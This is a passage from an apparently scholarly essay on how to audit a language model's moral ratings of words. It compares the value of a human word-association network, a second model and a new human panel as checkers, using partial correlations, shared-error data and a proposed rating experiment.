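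Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers seem right to almost everyone, so people would share some of these mistakes too. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

Choosing a more accurate checker doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree by chance. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both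 are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The simplest version of the measure is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two models matched on 91% of questions, $k$ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own version also counts different wrong answers as disagreements and takes account of how confident each model is.

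Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

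Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Suppose that several models are equally accurate and that each pair's errors correlate at $c$. Averaging $k$ of them leaves a share of the original error variance equal to

$$\frac{1}{k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)c.$$

At $c = 0.65$, averaging ten models leaves about 69% of a single model's error variance, and no number of models could bring it below 65%. In forecasting, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of a group of models had about twice the error of a human prediction market, where people repeatedly react to one another's bets. In an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues, a group of models did about as well as people who made separate forecasts. A panel of people rating words is more like those separate forecasters than a market, so the market comparison may exaggerate what an auditor would lose by using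 models.

None of these studies tested moral ratings, but they give an auditor reason to want a different kind of checker. Such a checker is useful only to the extent that it provides information about people's judgments that the model's own rating doesn't. A list of random numbers would be useless, even though its errors are independent of any model's.

### Measuring what a checker adds

Partial correlation measures how closely the network's scores track human moral ratings after accounting for the model's ratings. Suppose an auditor has moral ratings of many words from people and from the audited model. She draws the straight line that best predicts the human ratings from the model's, and records how far each human rating falls from the line. These leftovers are the model's departures from human judgment. She then does the same for the network's scores, again predicting them from the model's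 ratings. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers. Its square is the share of the variation in human ratings left unexplained by the model that the network explains.

She doesn't have to draw the lines, because three ordinary correlations are enough. With $H$ for people, $M$ for the model and $N$ for the network,

$$r_{HN\cdot M} = \frac{r_{HN} - r_{HM}\,r_{MN}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HM}^2)(1-r_{MN}^2)}}.$$

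To illustrate, let the model correlate with people at 0.9 and the network at 0.4. If their errors are independent, the model and the network correlate with each other only because both track people, so $r_{MN} = 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. Then

$$r_{HN\cdot M} = \frac{0.4 - 0.324}{\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.870}} \approx 0.187,$$

and the square is 0.035. The model leaves 19% of the variation in human ratings unexplained, and the network explains 3.5% of that remainder, or about 0.7% of the total. If the network correlated with people at 0.7, it would explain 15% of the remainder.

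If the network were replaced with another language model that also correlates with people at 0.9, and with the audited model at 0.95, the second model would explain 11% of the remainder, three times as much as the weaker network. The two models share most of their errors, but the second model's accuracy makes up for the overlap. It would explain less than the weaker network only if the two models correlated above about 0.98.

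These percentages are easier to judge as success rates. Suppose the auditor flags the tenth of words whose network scores are furthest above what the model's ratings predict. She counts a hit if the human rating is also in the top tenth of departures from the model's prediction. If the leftovers are normally distributed, the hit rates are:

| How the auditor chooses words | Share of remainder explained | Hits among flagged words |
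|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 10% |
| Network that correlates with people at 0.4 | 3.5% | 17% |
| Second model that correlates with the audited one at 0.95 | 11% | 23% |
| Network that correlates with people at 0.7 | 15% | 26% |

Even with independent errors, about five in six of the weaker network's flags would be false alarms by this standard. That may be acceptable if reviewing a word takes little effort, but a single flag is poor evidence that a model's judgment is idiosyncratic.

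The network would still add a little information if the auditor already had ratings from two models. The weaker network would explain 3.1% of what the average of both models' ratings left unexplained, compared with 3.5% of what one model's ratings left unexplained, so the second model supplies little of what the network adds.

### Putting in measured figures

Nobody has measured all three correlations on the same words. The overlap between models has the best evidence, though it comes from hiring. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings of the same pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences correlated at about 0.65. Two models that each correlate with people at 0.9, and whose errors correlate at 0.65, would correlate with each other at about 0.93, because

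$$0.81 + 0.19 \times 0.65 \approx 0.93.$$

The second model would then explain about 15% of the remainder, as much as the better network.

Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted error correlation is 0.74. By the same calculation, the models would correlate at 0.95, the value assumed above. At two standard deviations, the predicted error correlation is 0.91, almost exactly the point at which the second model loses its advantage over the weaker network. This extrapolation is risky with only 20 models, and moral ratings may behave differently from résumé ratings. Still, the case for using a network would grow stronger if models' errors continued to converge.

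The assumed correlation of 0.4 between the network and people's ratings is probably too high. The global network built from human associations correlated with the eMFD at 0.28. If it correlated that weakly with people's ratings, it would explain 1.6% of the variation left unexplained by a model that correlates with them at 0.9. The eMFD is a noisy target, so 0.4 is possible, but it is still a guess. The model's 0.9 may be too low for clear moral cases, where Cho and colleagues found correlations of about 0.98 for several models. A network at 0.4 would then explain only 0.7% of a much smaller remainder. If a model correlated with people's ratings at only 0.6, the same network would explain 11% of the remainder. The network should therefore be more useful to an auditor on topics where the model is weak, provided the network isn't weak on them too.

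### A little overlap removes the benefit

All these figures for the network assume that its errors are independent of the model's, and the result is very sensitive to this assumption. In the example, the network and the model correlate at 0.36. If they correlated at 0.44, the numerator of the formula would be zero and the network would add nothing. An error correlation of only about 0.21 would be enough to cause this, far below the 0.65 that Kim and colleagues measured between models. If the errors were more correlated than that, the partial correlation would be negative and the auditor's flags would do worse than random ones.

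GPT-4o's estimates for 117 categories correlated with human association scores at 0.565. If its estimates also correlated with people's direct ratings at 0.9, the association scores would need to correlate with those ratings above 0.51 to add anything to what GPT-4o already provides. This threshold may be too high for an audit of words, because category averages usually correlate more strongly than scores for single words.

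The volunteers had read much of the same news and fiction as the models, which is another reason, besides a shared Western slant, to expect some overlap. Networks and models may also make similar mistakes about meaning. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* reports that when GPT-4 rated how similar two verbs are, it made its largest errors on opposites, which it tended to rate as more similar than people did. It also overrated some complementary pairs, such as "win" and "defeat". A network has much the same weakness, because people often answer a word with its opposite. This need not affect GPT-4's direct moral ratings, but it shows that scores derived from people's responses can go wrong in the same way as a model's.

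If a panel's average rating includes some chance variation, part of the remainder is noise that no checker can predict. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.9, meaning that the averages of two similar panels would correlate at 0.9. The network at 0.4 would then explain only 1.0% of the remainder, and the one at 0.7 about 5%. The second model would still explain 11% if it correlated with the audited model at 0.95. A new panel as large as the original would explain 22%.

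### Network, second model or new panel

An auditor who needs to know whether people share a model's judgment can also ask them, which takes little time for single words. Conde and colleagues estimate that people can give trustworthy ratings of word features at about 1,000 an hour, and that 10 to 20 raters per word are usually enough. Having 20 people rate 200 flagged words would take 4,000 ratings, or about four hours of participants' time in total. Moral questions probably take longer than questions about how familiar a word is. At 15 seconds each, the same ratings would take about 17 hours.

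The number of raters depends on how closely they agree. If any two raters correlate at $r$, the average of $n$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

At $r = 0.2$, the low end of what Conde and colleagues consider typical, 16 raters give a reliability of 0.8 and 36 give 0.9. One such rater would correlate at 0.45 with the average of a very large panel. A network that correlates with people at 0.4 is therefore worth slightly less than one rater, and a network at 0.7 is worth about four. Collecting one rating for each of the 12,000 English cues would take only about 12 hours at Conde and colleagues' rate, or 50 hours at 15 seconds each.

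Low cost is thus a reason to use existing norms but not to collect new ones. The English norms took about 1.2 million trials, while twenty direct moral ratings for every cue would take 240,000 answers. Association data have many other uses, but someone who wanted only a moral benchmark for a new language would do better to collect moral ratings.

| | Word network | Second model | New human panel |
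|---|---|---|---|
| New data | None for existing cues | One or more short queries per item | About 20 ratings per item |
| What it can check | Mostly single words | Any text | Any text that people can rate |
| Main weakness | Associations that aren't judgments | Errors shared with the audited model | Noise and unrepresentative participants |
| What a reviewer can inspect | The responses behind a score | A generated explanation | The ratings, and reasons if the auditor asks for them |

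The second model is the most practical choice for dilemmas and other long descriptions, which the network can't score, but its agreement can give false confidence. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this overstated the accuracy of the weaker ones, because mistakes they shared with the first model were marked as correct.

Participants in a new panel may paste the questions into a chatbot, which would turn the human check into another model check. Conde and colleagues suggest testing whether any participant's answers correlate more with a popular model's than with other people's. In a moral audit, this test could wrongly flag a participant who honestly agrees with the model more than with the rest of the panel. Supervised sessions would be safer for a small study. The panel also has to represent the people whose judgment matters, which is harder than finding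 20 willing raters.

Of the panel, the network and the second model, only the panel measures people's moral judgments directly. The other two are ways to choose which items the panel rates, so an auditor should compare them by how many real departures from human judgment they find for the same number of human ratings.

### A test that would settle the matter

No published study appears to have made this comparison. Xiang and colleagues listed words on which the human and Llama networks differed, but didn't ask new participants about them. De Deyne and colleagues collected new word associations from people, but not moral ratings. Conde and colleagues describe a study with a closer design, in which Martínez, Molero and others had about 20 people rate each of 200 words for how pleasant or arousing it was. The researchers used the ratings to check a model's estimates across the whole range, not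 to test whether another measure could predict its errors.

A direct test could start with the English SWOW cues. Researchers would ask the audited model to rate how morally wrong or good the thing each cue names is, averaging over several wordings to reduce the yes/no bias. They would collect the same ratings from a second model and calculate polarity scores from the associations. They would use a few hundred words with human ratings to work out how to predict people's ratings from the model's and how large a departure should count as a hit. They would fix that threshold, the moral word list and any spreading parameters before going further.

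They would then choose three groups of words. One would contain the words whose network scores differ most from what the audited model's ratings predict, and another would be chosen the same way with the second model. The third would be chosen at random, because even random words will include some hits. The random words should match the others in how extreme the audited model's ratings are, since a model that already gives a word the lowest possible rating can't be too lenient about it.

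New participants would rate all the words in mixed order, without knowing how the researchers had chosen the words or what any model had answered. A flag would count as a hit only if people's ratings differed from the model's prediction by more than the threshold and in the direction the flag implied. Without the condition on direction, a flag that the model judges "snob" too harshly could count as a hit even when people judge it more harshly than the model does.

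The test needs more words than a typical rating study. If the true hit rates were 17% for the network and 10% for random words, each group would need about 400 words for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Distinguishing the network's 17% from a second model's 23% would take about 600 words per group. Three groups of 600 words with 20 raters per word would require 36,000 ratings, or 36 to 150 hours of participants' time. If noise in the ratings reduced the network's hit rate to 13%, distinguishing it from random words would take about 1,450 words per group.

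The most informative words would be those on which the two models agree and the network differs from both. If people sided with the network on these words more often than on random words, the network would be finding errors that the models share. It would then be worth using even if the second model had a higher hit rate overall. Otherwise, the auditor would do better to spend the same hours of human rating on words flagged by the second model and on a random sample, to catch errors that both models miss.
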